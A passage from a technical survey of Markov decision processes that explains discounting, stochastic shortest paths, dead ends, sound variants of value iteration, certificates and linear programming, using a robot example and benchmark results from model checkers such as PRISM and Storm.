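If several policies have the same probability of success, a γ close to 1 selects the one that needs the fewest steps on average, which can differ from the best policy for a long deadline. In the earlier example with two routes to certain success, discounting with γ = 0.99 gives the route that is quicker on average a value of 0.94 and the slower one 0.92, although the slower one is more likely to succeed within any sufficiently long deadline.

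### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

A small process can need a γ extremely close to 1. Suppose a controller can either jump, which succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise fails for good, or toss a fair coin until it shows 20 heads in a row. Any tail sends the process back to the start. Tossing succeeds with probability 1 but takes about 2.1 million tosses on average. Its discounted value is roughly 1 / (1 + 2.1 million · (1 − γ)), which is higher than 0.4 only if 1 − γ is below about 0.0000007. With γ = 0.9999, the controller therefore jumps and succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 1. Requiring one more head adds one state and roughly halves the largest 1 − γ for which the controller tosses. For 60 heads, 1 − γ must be smaller than the difference between 1 and the largest 64-bit floating-point number below it.

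*On discounted approximations of undiscounted stochastic games and Markov decision processes* (2013) proves that for long-run average reward, a more general objective than reachability, the discount factor may need to be exponentially close to 1, even with one player, a single random state, and simple numbers as rewards and probabilities. When two players move at the same time, the known guarantee uses discount factors even closer to 1. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* proves a given accuracy for every discount factor above 1 − 2^(−2^B), where B depends on the game and the accuracy. Writing out such a factor in binary takes about 2^B digits, so the paper uses a compressed description.

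An algorithm that first discounts and then solves must therefore not slow down as γ approaches 1. Lu and colleagues note that the known bound for one standard method grows with 1/(1 − γ). They designed a solver for deterministic games whose number of operations does not depend on γ.

Baier, Klein and colleagues conclude that discounting "makes little sense" for reachability probabilities, because a verifier wants a number that is meaningful for the system itself. Discounting can still be useful when an error in a known direction is acceptable. Otsubo wants policies whose probability of failure stays below a limit, and replaces that probability with its discounted version. The random stops that discounting introduces can only add failures, so any policy that meets the limit with them also meets it without them.

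### Discounted rewards as a reachability problem

The reduction also works the other way: a discounted problem whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 is itself a reachability problem. Add a goal state and a failure state, and let action a in state s have these outcomes:

- with probability γ · P(s, a, t), the process moves to state t;
- with probability (1 − γ) · r(s, a), it moves to the goal;
- with probability (1 − γ) · (1 − r(s, a)), it moves to the failure state.

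The random stop now decides between success and failure, and the reward is the chance that it decides for success. If y(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal, then

y(s) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · Σₜ P(s, a, t) · y(t)].

Multiplying the discounted equation by 1 − γ gives the equation for y. Each equation has only one solution, so y is 1 − γ times the discounted value.

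For example, suppose a machine can run gently and earn 0.5 a day forever, or run hard and earn 1 a day, but with a probability of 0.2 of breaking down permanently at the end of each day. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for running gently and 1 / (1 − 0.9 · 0.8), about 3.57, for running hard. In the reachability version, running gently reaches the goal with probability 0.5, and running hard with probability about 0.357.

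Rewards outside this range need rescaling. Adding a constant k to every reward, including rewards in states where the process has come to rest, adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. Dividing all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking. Without discounting, adding a constant may change the ranking, because a positive constant favours long runs over short ones.

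*Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) uses this reduction for Markov chains in which each state has its own discount factor. For games in which two players take turns, Lu and colleagues recount Andersson and Miltersen's proof that a fast algorithm for reachability games would give one for discounted games, and vice versa.

### A cost for every step

To make the robot hurry, a modeller can subtract a penalty for each step instead of discounting. Let every action in the rooms have penalty c, and let G and F have none. Jumping has the value 0.4 − c. Climbing in B satisfies b = 0.3 − c + 0.4b, so b = 0.5 − c/0.6, and walking to B first subtracts another c. The two plans are equally good at c = 0.06, and jumping is better for larger c.

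Walking and then climbing takes 1 + 1/0.6, about 2.67 steps, on average, and jumping takes one. The additional 1.67 steps raise the probability of success by 0.1, so the threshold is a penalty of 0.06 per step. If the program mistakenly counts success twice, the threshold becomes 0.12, and with a penalty of 0.1 per step the robot walks when it should jump.

With any positive cost, walking back and forth forever has an infinite total cost, and returning from B to A is strictly worse than climbing. A cost below 0.06 therefore gives the robot the right policy without merging any states. But this limit depends on the process, and in the coin-tossing example the cost must stay below about 0.0000003.

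### Stochastic shortest paths

In many planning problems, the controller can reach the goal with certainty, and the aim is to do so efficiently. Eaton and Zadeh studied an early version, in which a pursuer tries to catch a randomly moving target in the least expected time. They defined the state as the positions of both pursuer and target, so catching the target meant reaching one of certain states. Later authors renamed the problem twice before Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis called it the *stochastic shortest path problem*.

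In their definition, the process has a goal state that it cannot leave and where every action has zero cost. In every other state, each action has a cost, which may be negative, and the controller minimises the expected total cost. A memoryless deterministic policy is *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. At least one proper policy must exist, and every improper policy must have infinite expected total cost from at least one state.

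Under these conditions, and with finitely many actions, the equation in the last row of the table has exactly one finite solution. Suppose x solves it, and let μ be a policy that takes a minimising action in each state. Then x(s) equals the expected cost of the first n steps under μ plus the average of x over the states where the process is after n steps. This average stays bounded as n grows, so the expected cost does too. An improper policy would have unbounded cost from some state, so μ is proper, and x is its cost. Now let y be another solution, and let ν be the proper policy obtained from y in the same way. The actions of ν may not be minimising for x, so x(s) is at most the expected cost of n steps under ν plus the average of x after those steps. As n grows, the probability that the process has reached the goal, where x is 0, tends to 1, so this bound tends to the cost of ν, which is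 y(s). Hence x ≤ y, and the same argument with x and y swapped gives y ≤ x.

Every policy that takes a minimising action in each state is also optimal here, which is not true of reachability. The proof requires never reaching the goal to have infinite cost. If reachability is coded as a cost problem, with a cost of −1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, this condition fails because never reaching the goal costs 0. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with two states between which the process can move at no cost. From one of them it can also enter the goal at a cost of −1. Giving both states the same value solves the equation whenever that value is −1 or less. Similarly, for the robot's rooms with F at 0, every common value of −0.5 or less is a solution.

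Guillot and Stauffer (2017) later relaxed the conditions in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*. They require only that the goal be reachable from every state and that no cycle of transitions have a negative total cost. The robot's problem meets both requirements if F has a zero-cost transition to the end of the process, since walking back and forth costs 0. The optimal cost is then well defined, but the equation still has the false solutions.

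### When success is not certain

Suppose every step outside G costs the robot 1, including steps in F. The robot fails to reach G with probability at least 0.5 under every policy, so every policy has infinite expected cost. Minimizing expected cost therefore does not favor climbing over walking back and forth forever.

Buffet's *Fast Reachability Analysis for Uncertain SSPs* describes a graph search for "dangerous" states, from which the process may reach a dead end under every policy. If dead ends have infinite cost, so do dangerous states. The search marks a state if each of its actions may lead to a dead end or an already marked state. It misses some states with infinite cost, including both of the robot's rooms, because walking and returning avoid F but never reach G. The earlier search for states of value 1 is the right test, because a state has finite cost exactly when some policy reaches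 the goal from it with probability 1.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two ways to plan when some risk of failure is unavoidable. The first assigns failure a finite penalty. In the paper's example, a private jet would almost certainly get a traveller to a concert in another city on the same day, but a cheap flight with a connection is the sensible choice if missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket. The second treats failure as worse than any expense, as in an ascent of Mount Everest.

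**A finite penalty.** The obvious rule is to charge a penalty D on entering a dead end. It has an odd consequence. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε · (D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise ends in a dead end. The expected cost is D + ε, more than that of the dead end itself. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the controller pay D and give up in any state:

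x(s) = min(D, minₐ [c(s, a) + Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t)]).

Giving up acts as an extra action that leads to the goal with certainty at cost D, so this is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

With a cost of 1 per step, jumping from A costs 1 + 0.6D, and walking and then climbing costs about 2.67 + 0.5D. The robot gives up at once if D is below 2.5, jumps if D is between 2.5 and about 16.7, and walks if D is larger. The upper threshold is 1/0.06 because a penalty of D with a step cost of 1 gives the same trade-off as a reward of 1 with a step cost of 1/D.

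Kolobov and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. Above it, the best policies are exactly those that maximize the probability of success before considering cost. At or below it, a best policy may not maximize that probability. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3.

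They knew of no principled way to choose D, but reported that a guess usually works. On 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 always gave a policy that was also best for an infinite penalty, and solving with D = 500 was at least ten times as fast as handling the infinite penalty directly. A guess can fail in the coin-tossing example, where tossing is better than jumping only if D exceeds about 3.5 million.

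With an infinite penalty, Kolobov and colleagues compare policies by their probability of success and use cost only to break ties. Planning researchers call the problem of finding the highest probability MAXPROB. Its Bellman equation is the one for reachability and has the same false solutions. Kolobov and colleagues' solver includes a step to remove the "traps" in which a policy can cycle forever.

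Once the highest probabilities V are known, their method works in three steps:

1. Delete the dead ends, and delete every action whose average of V is below V(s).
2. Replace each remaining probability P(s, a, t) by P(s, a, t) · V(t) / V(s), the probability of that transition among runs that go on to succeed.
3. Solve the resulting stochastic shortest path problem.

In the robot example, V is 0.5 in both rooms, so jumping is removed. Climbing now leads to G with probability 0.3 · 1/0.5 = 0.6 and stays in B with probability 0.4. The expected number of steps to G is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 when climbing from B and 2.67 when walking from A. Returning from B takes 1 + 2.67 = 3.67 expected steps, so it no longer ties with climbing, and the robot climbs.

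This criterion counts only the costs of successful runs. Otsubo describes a variant by Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch that also counts the costs of a failed run up to the point where success becomes impossible. For the robot, the two criteria agree because the number of climbs does not depend on whether the last one ends in G or F.

Otsubo objects that putting probability first can be too cautious, and instead minimises the cost among all policies whose probability of failure is at most a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.6, the robot may jump, and a successful run takes one step instead of an average of 2.67. If the limit is 0.55, jumping alone is too risky, but tossing a coin at the start to choose between jumping and walking meets the limit exactly, and successful runs take about 1.9 steps on average. Randomising never helps when the only goal is to reach the target, but it can help under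 such a limit, and Otsubo's optimal policies are random mixtures of deterministic ones.

### Two conventions for runs that miss the target

Verification tools can also compute the expected reward collected before the process reaches a target set. In their work on certificates, Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish two conventions for runs that never reach the target. One, which they describe as standard in the literature and in tool competitions, assigns these runs an infinite reward. The other counts whatever reward they collect along the way.

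The cost assigned to runs that miss G can decide which solution of the equations is the minimal cost. Suppose the robot can walk between A and B for free, and a climb from B costs 1 and always reaches G. The minimal costs a from A and b from B satisfy a = b and b = min(a, 1), and any common value from 0 to 1 solves these equations. If a run that misses G costs infinity, the robot has to climb, and the minimal cost is 1, the greatest solution. If such a run costs only what the robot spends along the way, the robot can walk back and forth forever for free, and the minimal cost is 0, the least solution.

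In general, if runs that miss the target keep the reward they collect, the expected reward is the least solution of the Bellman equations. If those runs instead receive infinite reward, the expected reward may be neither the least nor the greatest solution. Suppose a state has reward 1, and the process moves from it to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays. The equation x = 1 + x/2 holds for x = 2, the true value, and also for x = ∞. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude the infinite solution by checking that states which reach the target with probability 1 have finite values.

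The coding from the start of this section works under the convention that a run keeps the reward it has collected, since a run that misses T has earned 0. It fails under the other convention, which gives infinite reward to a run that misses T. If the robot earns 1 on entering G and the target set is {G}, every policy misses G with probability at least 0.5 and so has infinite expected reward. A tool that uses this convention gives the right answer if the modeller merges the two rooms and makes {G, F} the target set, still giving a reward only for entering G. Every run then ends in G or F, and the maximal expected reward is 0.5 under either convention.

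## Value iteration and how to know when to stop

Value iteration computes the recursion V₀, V₁, V₂, … step by step. The values rise towards the maximal probabilities but in most processes never reach them, so a program needs a stopping rule. Programs usually stop once no value changes by more than a small threshold in one update. Baier and colleagues found this rule in the model checkers (programs that check a system against a specification) PRISM, MRMC and IscasMC, and in other software for MDPs.

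### Small changes and large errors

Suppose that from some state the process moves to G with probability one in a million, to F with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. It is equally likely to end in G or F, so the state has value 0.5. The first update raises its value from 0 to 0.000001. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, a common choice, the program stops there and returns 0.000001.

Each update removes only two millionths of the remaining error. The error is therefore about 500,000 times the latest change, and the program would need about 6.6 million updates to come within 10⁻⁶ of 0.5. Some programs divide each change by the new value before comparing it with the threshold. In this example, that relative rule stops after about 550,000 updates and returns 1/3.

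A program can fix this case by solving the loop directly, dividing the probability of moving to G by the probability of leaving the state to get 0.5. This does not help when a loop runs through several states. In an example by Haddad and Monmege, two rows of states lead away from a middle state, one to G and the other to F. Each step goes one place farther along the row or back to the middle, with probability 1/2 each. By symmetry, the middle state has value 0.5. With ten steps to the end of each row and a threshold of 10⁻³, PRISM stopped after 10 updates and returned 0.000977. Under the relative rule it returned 0.198 after 780 updates. It reported convergence both times. On a version with 41 states, Baier and colleagues got 0.1943 from PRISM and 0 from MRMC.

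Errors on ordinary models are usually much smaller. Baier and colleagues compared PRISM's results on 294 benchmark problems with exact results or reliable bounds, using a threshold of 10⁻⁶. The error exceeded this threshold in 67 cases, 10⁻⁴ in 17 and 10⁻³ in two. In those two, the quantity computed was an expected number of steps in the thousands. However, in their separate work on a simplified model of an error handler, value iteration gave a probability of 0.329 when the correct value was 0.687. A user cannot tell from the output alone whether the error is small or large.

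### How slow value iteration can be

In a single row of n undecided states that ends in G, suppose each step moves the process one place forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the start. This is the earlier game of tossing a coin until it shows n heads in a row, so every state has value 1. After k updates, the computed value of the starting state is the probability of seeing n heads in a row within k tosses. It is 0 for the first n − 1 updates and then rises slowly. For n = 20, value iteration needs about 29 million updates to bring the error below 10⁻⁶, and each additional state roughly doubles the number. A search for states of value 1 would settle this row without any iteration, but it does not help with the two-row version, where value iteration is just as slow.

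Haddad and Monmege published the first bound on the speed of convergence. They merge the end components, so that the process ends with probability 1 under every policy, and then sort the states into layers. Layer 0 contains the terminal states. A remaining state belongs to the next layer if each of its actions can lead in one step to a layer already built. Let I be the index of the last layer and η the smallest positive transition probability. From any state, under any policy, the process ends within I steps with probability at least η^I. The probability that it has not ended after m · I steps is therefore at most (1 − η^I)^m.

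This probability also bounds the error of value iteration. An optimal policy succeeds within k steps with probability at most Vₖ(s), and it can succeed later only if the process is still undecided after k steps. The number of updates that guarantees an error of at most ε is therefore

I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the row of 20 states, I = 20 and η = 1/2, and the bound is about 290 million updates, ten times the number actually needed.

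The bound can be much looser. If a tail leaves the process where it is instead of sending it back, I and η stay the same, so the bound is still 290 million. But the process now only has to collect 20 heads in total, so fewer than 100 updates suffice.

An analysis in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two rows. For a fixed policy, the probability of still being undecided eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, called the spectral radius of the transition matrix between undecided states. The *spectral gap* is 1 minus the largest such factor over all policies. The number of updates needed to get close enough to recover the exact answer grows at most in proportion to n · log(2D) divided by the gap, where n is the number of states and D is the largest denominator needed to write one state's probabilities as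 fractions.

In the row where tails do no harm, the gap is 1/2 for every n, while the older measure of speed, based on the chance of finishing within n steps, is at most 1/(n(2ⁿ − 1)). In the row where tails lead back to the start, the gap is about 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, so the new bound is also exponential, as it has to be. The new analysis weights the states so that every update shrinks the weighted error from any starting vector, whereas the older one guaranteed progress only over blocks of n updates.

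### Interval iteration

*Interval iteration*, the method of Haddad and Monmege, runs value iteration from both sides. After merging the end components, the program does the following:

1. Set two vectors x and y to 1 on the target and 0 on the dead ends. In every other state, set x to 0 and y to 1.
2. Apply the Bellman operator to both vectors.
3. Repeat step 2 until y − x is at most ε in every state.

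The values in x never decrease, the values in y never increase, and the true values always lie between them. After k updates, x gives the highest probability of reaching the target within k steps, and y gives the highest probability of not reaching a dead end within k steps. They differ by at most the highest probability, over all policies, that the process has reached neither the target nor a dead end after k steps, so the bound above also limits the running time of interval iteration.

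The merged running example has the equation v = max(0.4, 0.3 + 0.4v).

| Updates | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.484 | 0.532 |
| 4 | 0.4936 | 0.5128 |
| 5 | 0.49744 | 0.50512 |

After five updates, the midpoint, 0.50128, is guaranteed to be within 0.004 of the true value. Narrowing the whole interval to a width of 0.001 takes eight updates, while the general bound is 20. Without the merging, the upper values of both rooms would stay at 1 forever.

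On the model with two rows of ten steps, a prototype by Haddad and Monmege took 10,548 updates and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. PRISM had stopped after 10 or 780 updates, so most of the additional work was needed to get the right answer. If only one starting state matters, the program can save updates by stopping when that state's interval is narrow enough. In one of their examples with n states, this happens after n − 1 updates, whereas another state needs a number of updates proportional to n². The program can also run only the lower iteration at first and later get its first upper vector by adding the guaranteed error bound to the lower one. In favourable cases this nearly halves the time.

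Baier and colleagues sped up interval iteration by solving one strongly connected component at a time, each after all the others reachable from it. Once a component is solved to accuracy ε, its states become terminal, with their lower bounds as values in the lower iteration and their upper bounds as values in the upper one. Errors do not accumulate across components, because a value is an average of terminal values, and if these are uncertain by at most ε, so is their average.

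They also extended the method to expected rewards, where 1 is no longer an upper bound to start from. They get the starting vector by bounding the expected number of visits to each state. If the process returns to a state with probability at most 1 − d each time it leaves, it visits the state at most 1/d times on average. The program computes a suitable d for every state from the layers, multiplies 1/d by the largest reward in that state, and adds up the products. If every step in the falling-back row has reward 1, this gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 for the starting state, which is exactly the expected number of steps.

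### Sound value iteration

Interval iteration is slow on the state that a run leaves with probability two in a million, because the upper value falls from 1 as slowly as the lower value rises from 0. Quatmann and Katoen's *sound value iteration* (2018) finds the answer there in one update. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) explains the method for Markov chains. After k updates, the method has computed two numbers for each undecided state s, the probability x(s) of reaching the target within k steps and the probability y(s) of still being undecided after k steps. It must then determine how likely the undecided runs are to reach the target eventually.

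Let u be the highest value among the undecided states, and suppose that state z has it. Wherever the process is after k steps, its value there is at most u, so u ≤ x(z) + y(z) · u, which gives

u ≤ x(z) / (1 − y(z)).

The identity of z is unknown, so the program uses the largest of these fractions over all undecided states as the upper bound u on their values. The smallest fraction is a lower bound l. The value of s lies between x(s) + y(s) · l and x(s) + y(s) · u. For the slow state, the first update gives x = 0.000001 and 1 − y = 0.000002, so the largest and smallest fractions are both 0.5 and the interval closes immediately. In an example from the 2025 paper, iteration with ordinary upper and lower bounds takes 682 updates to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶, while sound value iteration takes one.

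When the controller has a choice, the best action can depend on the unknown u. In the merged robot example, climbing has value 0.3 + 0.4u and jumping has value 0.4, so climbing is better only if u is above 0.25. The program therefore chooses actions using its current upper bound and tracks how low u can go before the choice changes. Here the first update selects climbing, and the fraction is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is above 0.25, so the answer is final.

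Long loops remain hard. In the model with two rows, the state next to G reaches G with probability 1/2 in one step and otherwise returns to the middle. Its fraction stays close to 1, and the fraction for the state next to F stays close to 0, until the process has probably ended. Reaching that point again takes exponentially many updates, and the two bounds are far apart until then.

### Optimistic value iteration

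*Optimistic value iteration*, which Hartmanns and Kaminski introduced in 2020, first runs ordinary value iteration with the unsound stopping rule. It then adds ε to every undecided value and applies the Bellman operator once to this candidate. If no entry rises, the candidate is an upper bound by fixed point induction. The values before adding ε are lower bounds, so the program can stop with an interval of width ε. If any entry rises, the program discards the candidate and continues value iteration from the lower bounds with a smaller threshold.

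In the merged robot example, five updates give 0.49744. For ε = 0.005, the candidate is 0.50244. The update lowers it to 0.500976, so the test succeeds. For ε = 0.001, the candidate is 0.49844. The update raises it to 0.499376, so it cannot serve as an upper bound. If the equation has only one solution, a candidate that rises in every state is a lower bound.

The test detects the mistake in the first example of this section. Value iteration stops there at 0.000001, the candidate is 0.000002, and the update raises it to almost 0.000003. The program then has to continue, possibly for millions more updates.

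### Guessing value iteration

All these methods need exponentially many updates in the worst case, even for Markov chains. In 2025, Chatterjee and colleagues reduced this number with *guessing value iteration*. Its basic step, described earlier, makes one state terminal with a guessed value, solves the rest, and updates that state once to see whether the guess was too low or too high. Each repetition guesses the midpoint of the remaining interval, which halves the interval. When a guess is very close to the true value, the update changes it too little for a program with limited accuracy to detect the direction of the change. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that any guess the update changes this little is within a small margin of the true value, so the program accepts it.

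The algorithm chooses which states to guess using only the graph, not the probabilities. The *level* of a state is its shortest distance to a terminal state, and interval iteration on a Markov chain is fast if the chain has few levels. If a chain with n states has k levels, some level in the middle third contains at most 3n/k states. Making all the states of that level terminal removes at least a third of the levels. The algorithm repeats this until at most √n levels remain, by which point it has selected at most 9√n states. The search takes almost linear time.

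The guesses are nested, so for each guess in the first selected state, the program has to solve the chain with guesses in the second, and for each of those, guesses in the third, and so on. The number of updates is at most n · log(1/ε)/η raised to a constant multiple of √n, which grows more slowly than any exponential function of n when η and ε are fixed. For the falling-back row with 10,000 states, a dozen guesses leave at most 100 levels. The general bound for 100 levels still includes a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰, which is far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but too large to be practical. The theorem describes how the number of updates grows with n, and the paper's software works differently.

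For MDPs, it is still open whether a fast graph search can give the same saving. The relevant levels are those of the Markov chain that an optimal policy produces, and that policy is not known in advance. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a slow row in which every other state also offers a coin toss between success and failure. Every state is then only a few steps from a terminal state, so the graph has few levels. But the toss is worth 0.5 and continuing along the row is worth 1, so an optimal policy never chooses the toss and value iteration remains slow.

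The software guesses the value of one state at a time. It uses a short random walk on the graph to look for a state that has a wide interval and is closely connected to other states with wide intervals. It then guesses the midpoint of that state's interval and iterates. If the lower value calculated for the state rises above the guess, the guess was too low, and all the values from that calculation become lower bounds for the original problem. The software reuses them in the next round and gives the upper bounds the same number of ordinary updates.

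### How the methods compare on benchmarks

Chatterjee and colleagues built guessing value iteration into the model checker Storm and compared it with the other three methods on the 636 problems of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection that tool developers share. They left out 162 problems on which at least one method failed or ran for more than 600 seconds. The results on the remaining 474 problems were as follows.

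| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| 170 | All four methods finished within 0.1 seconds |
| 135 | The slowest method took at most 10% longer than the fastest |
| 83 | One of the three older methods was the fastest |
| 86 | Guessing value iteration was the fastest |

The choice of method hardly mattered for 305 of the 474 problems. In the 86 cases that guessing won, it was on average 1.33 times as fast as interval iteration, 2.71 times as fast as optimistic value iteration and 1.28 times as fast as sound value iteration. In the 83 cases that it lost, sound value iteration was on average 1.16 times as fast as guessing, optimistic value iteration was 1.03 times as fast, and interval iteration was slightly slower. Because the groups depend on which method won, the first averages overstate the gain a user should expect on a new model.

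The results on the excluded problems suggest the opposite. All four methods failed on 153 of them. Of the few that at least one method solved, sound value iteration solved seven, optimistic value iteration six, and interval iteration and guessing three each.

The exponential worst case rarely occurs in this collection. Chatterjee and colleagues also varied the required accuracy and found that it clearly affected their software's running time in only two models, a randomized consensus protocol and a manufacturing system with repairs. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers on verification benchmarks, although linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

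### Certificates

A program that implements a sound method can still contain errors, but a certificate lets someone check the result without trusting the program. In their 2025 work on certificates, Chatterjee and colleagues start from the test that optimistic value iteration uses, which applies the Bellman operator once to a given vector. If no entry rises, the vector is an upper bound for every policy, however it was found. For the original robot, with its two separate rooms, suppose the vector is 0.6 in both rooms. Walking and returning give 0.6, jumping gives 0.4, and climbing gives 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.54. No entry rises, so 0.6 is an upper bound.

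The corresponding test for lower bounds, that no entry falls, is not enough. With 0.9 in both rooms no entry falls, yet the true value is 0.5. A lower bound also needs the distance function from the discussion of end components. At 0.9 no finite distances exist, so the checker rejects the claim. At 0.45 the climb has value 0.48, which gives distances of 1 for B and 2 for A, and the checker accepts. Together, the two certificates prove that both values lie between 0.45 and 0.6.

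Interval iteration produces tighter certificates as a by-product. An update never lowers its lower vectors or raises its upper vectors, so the last pair passes the two tests. Each room receives the value of the merged state, and a graph search then gives the distances.

Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extended certificates to questions with several requirements at once, such as whether a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. They also certify the list of maximal end components, on which such questions depend. Their certificates identify a *witnessing subsystem*, a part of the model that is enough to prove the claim. For the robot in room B, the states B and G with the climbing action are enough to prove that it can succeed with probability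 0.5. A small witness can help an engineer see why a probability is high.

### Rounding errors

The argument that interval iteration yields certificates assumes exact arithmetic. Model checkers usually calculate with 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. The number 0.3 has no finite binary expansion, so the program already works with a slightly different model of the robot. Each multiplication and addition may add another rounding error. Near the solution, an update changes the values by less than these errors, so a lower bound that should rise may fall instead. The vector can be very close to the true values and still fail the one-update test when a checker repeats the update with exact fractions.

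Using exact fractions throughout would avoid this, but their numerators and denominators can become very long. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore use fractions only for the check, and they repair the iteration in two ways.

*Safe rounding* makes the processor round every result down in the lower iteration and up in the upper one. The bounds are then always valid, but the rounding can slow convergence or stop it before the interval is narrow enough.

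*Smoothing* replaces the operator B by a weighted average of the old vector and the updated one,

x ↦ γ · x + (1 − γ) · B(x),

with a number γ between 0 and 1 (here a smoothing weight and no longer a discount factor). The solutions stay the same, and a vector that passes the one-update test for the smoothed operator passes it for B too. Because the program moves only part of the way in each update, the values keep moving strictly in one direction in the long run, which makes it less likely that a rounding error reverses an entry. The price is speed. For the merged robot with γ = 0.05, each update multiplies the error by 0.43 instead of 0.4 once climbing is the best action. With γ = 0.95 the factor is 0.97, and an interval of width 0.001 takes about 225 updates instead of 8.

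Chatterjee and colleagues tested these repairs in Storm on problems from the public benchmark set and on 71 additional models with end components, which the set lacks. Each run had 900 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory, and the two bounds had to agree to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁶. Plain interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Each repair reduced their number, and the best variant combined safe rounding with light smoothing (γ = 0.05). Smoothing alone worked better with γ close to 1, and best at 0.9. Policy iteration with fractions, an exact method, never produced an invalid certificate. It ran out of time or memory on some problems that interval iteration solved, and interval iteration did so on some that policy iteration solved. Together, policy iteration and the best variant of interval iteration certified 396 of 447 problems.

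Producing a certificate usually made the exact method at most twice as slow and interval iteration about 1.5 to 4 times as slow. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than ten million usually ran out of time. The separate checker usually needed at most 30 seconds for models with up to a million states and spent much of that time reading the files. The checks also exposed programming errors in Storm while the researchers were writing the new code. The proof does not cover Storm's earlier translation of an engineer's description of a system into states and probabilities, so a mistake there would still go unnoticed.

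## Linear programming, policy iteration and the complexity of exact answers

Value iteration gives an interval around the maximal reachability probability. If the transition probabilities are rational, this probability is rational too, and a program can compute it exactly. Some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, and the values of a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two determinants, and the number of bits needed to write it down is polynomial in the size of the input. The difficulty is finding the optimal values without trying exponentially many policies.

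### The least solution as a linear program

By fixed point induction, every non-negative vector x that is 1 on the target and satisfies B(x) ≤ x is at least as large as V in every state. V also satisfies these conditions, so it is the smallest such vector. The maximum over actions in B(x) is at most x(s) exactly when each of its terms is, so one linear inequality for each action in each state can replace the condition B(x) ≤ x. V is therefore the solution of the following problem.

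Minimise Σₛ x(s) subject to

- x(s) = 1 for every s in T,
- x(s) ≥ 0 for every s,
- x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every s outside T and every action a in A(s).

A problem of this form, minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities, is a *linear program*. Any other vector that meets the conditions is at least as large as V in every entry and larger in at least one, so its sum is larger and V is the only optimal solution.

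For the robot, write a, b and f for the values of A, B and F. The conditions are a ≥ b for walking, a ≥ 0.4 + 0.6f for jumping, b ≥ a for returning and b ≥ 0.3 + 0.3f + 0.4b for climbing. The walking and returning conditions give a = b, and the climbing condition simplifies to b ≥ 0.5 + 0.5f. The sum is smallest when f = 0 and a = b = 0.5. The false solution with 0.8 in both rooms also meets the conditions, but its sum is larger. Minimising the sum gives the least solution, so there is no need to search for dead ends or merge end components.

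The states in the sum can have any positive weights without changing the solution. If only one starting state matters, minimising its value is enough, though the values of other states may then be too high.

The program for the minimal probability reverses the inequalities and maximises the sum subject to x(s) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every action. The zero states must be found first, because with only F set to 0, the program would return 0.4 for both of the robot's rooms instead of 0.

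### The dual program and the flow of runs

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with one variable for each inequality of the first and, whenever an optimal solution exists, the same optimal value. For reachability, the variable y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the controller takes action a in state s. The weight w(s) of a state in the first program becomes the number of runs that start there. The dual is to choose numbers y(s, a) ≥ 0 that maximise the expected number of runs entering T,

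Σ y(s, a) · P(s, a, T),

where P(s, a, T) is the probability that the action leads straight into the target. In every state s outside T, the numbers must satisfy

Σₐ y(s, a) ≤ w(s) + Σ y(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s),

with the last sum over all states s′ outside T and their actions a′. The controller cannot act in a state more often than runs start or arrive there. It may act less often, which means that it abandons some runs.

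Let one run of the robot start in A. The conditions are

walk + jump ≤ 1 + return,
return + climb ≤ walk + 0.4 · climb,

and the quantity to maximise is 0.4 · jump + 0.3 · climb. One walk and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 climbs meet both conditions and give 0.5. No other choice does better, because half of the first inequality plus half of the second is 0.5 · jump + 0.3 · climb ≤ 0.5. The two halves used as multipliers are the values of the rooms from the first program.

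The dual solution gives a policy that chooses each action in a state with probability proportional to its flow. Here the robot walks in A and climbs in B. The solution is not unique, since adding any number k of round trips, for a total of 1 + k walks and k returns, leaves the objective unchanged. The policy then returns from B with probability k/(k + 1.67) and climbs otherwise. It still succeeds with probability 0.5, because the robot eventually climbs until it ends in G or F. In general, flow that circulates forever adds nothing to the number of runs entering T, so the policy reaches T with at least the probability given by the flow. Choosing actions from the values alone is less reliable, because returning and climbing tie at 0.5 in B, and a robot that always returns never reaches G.

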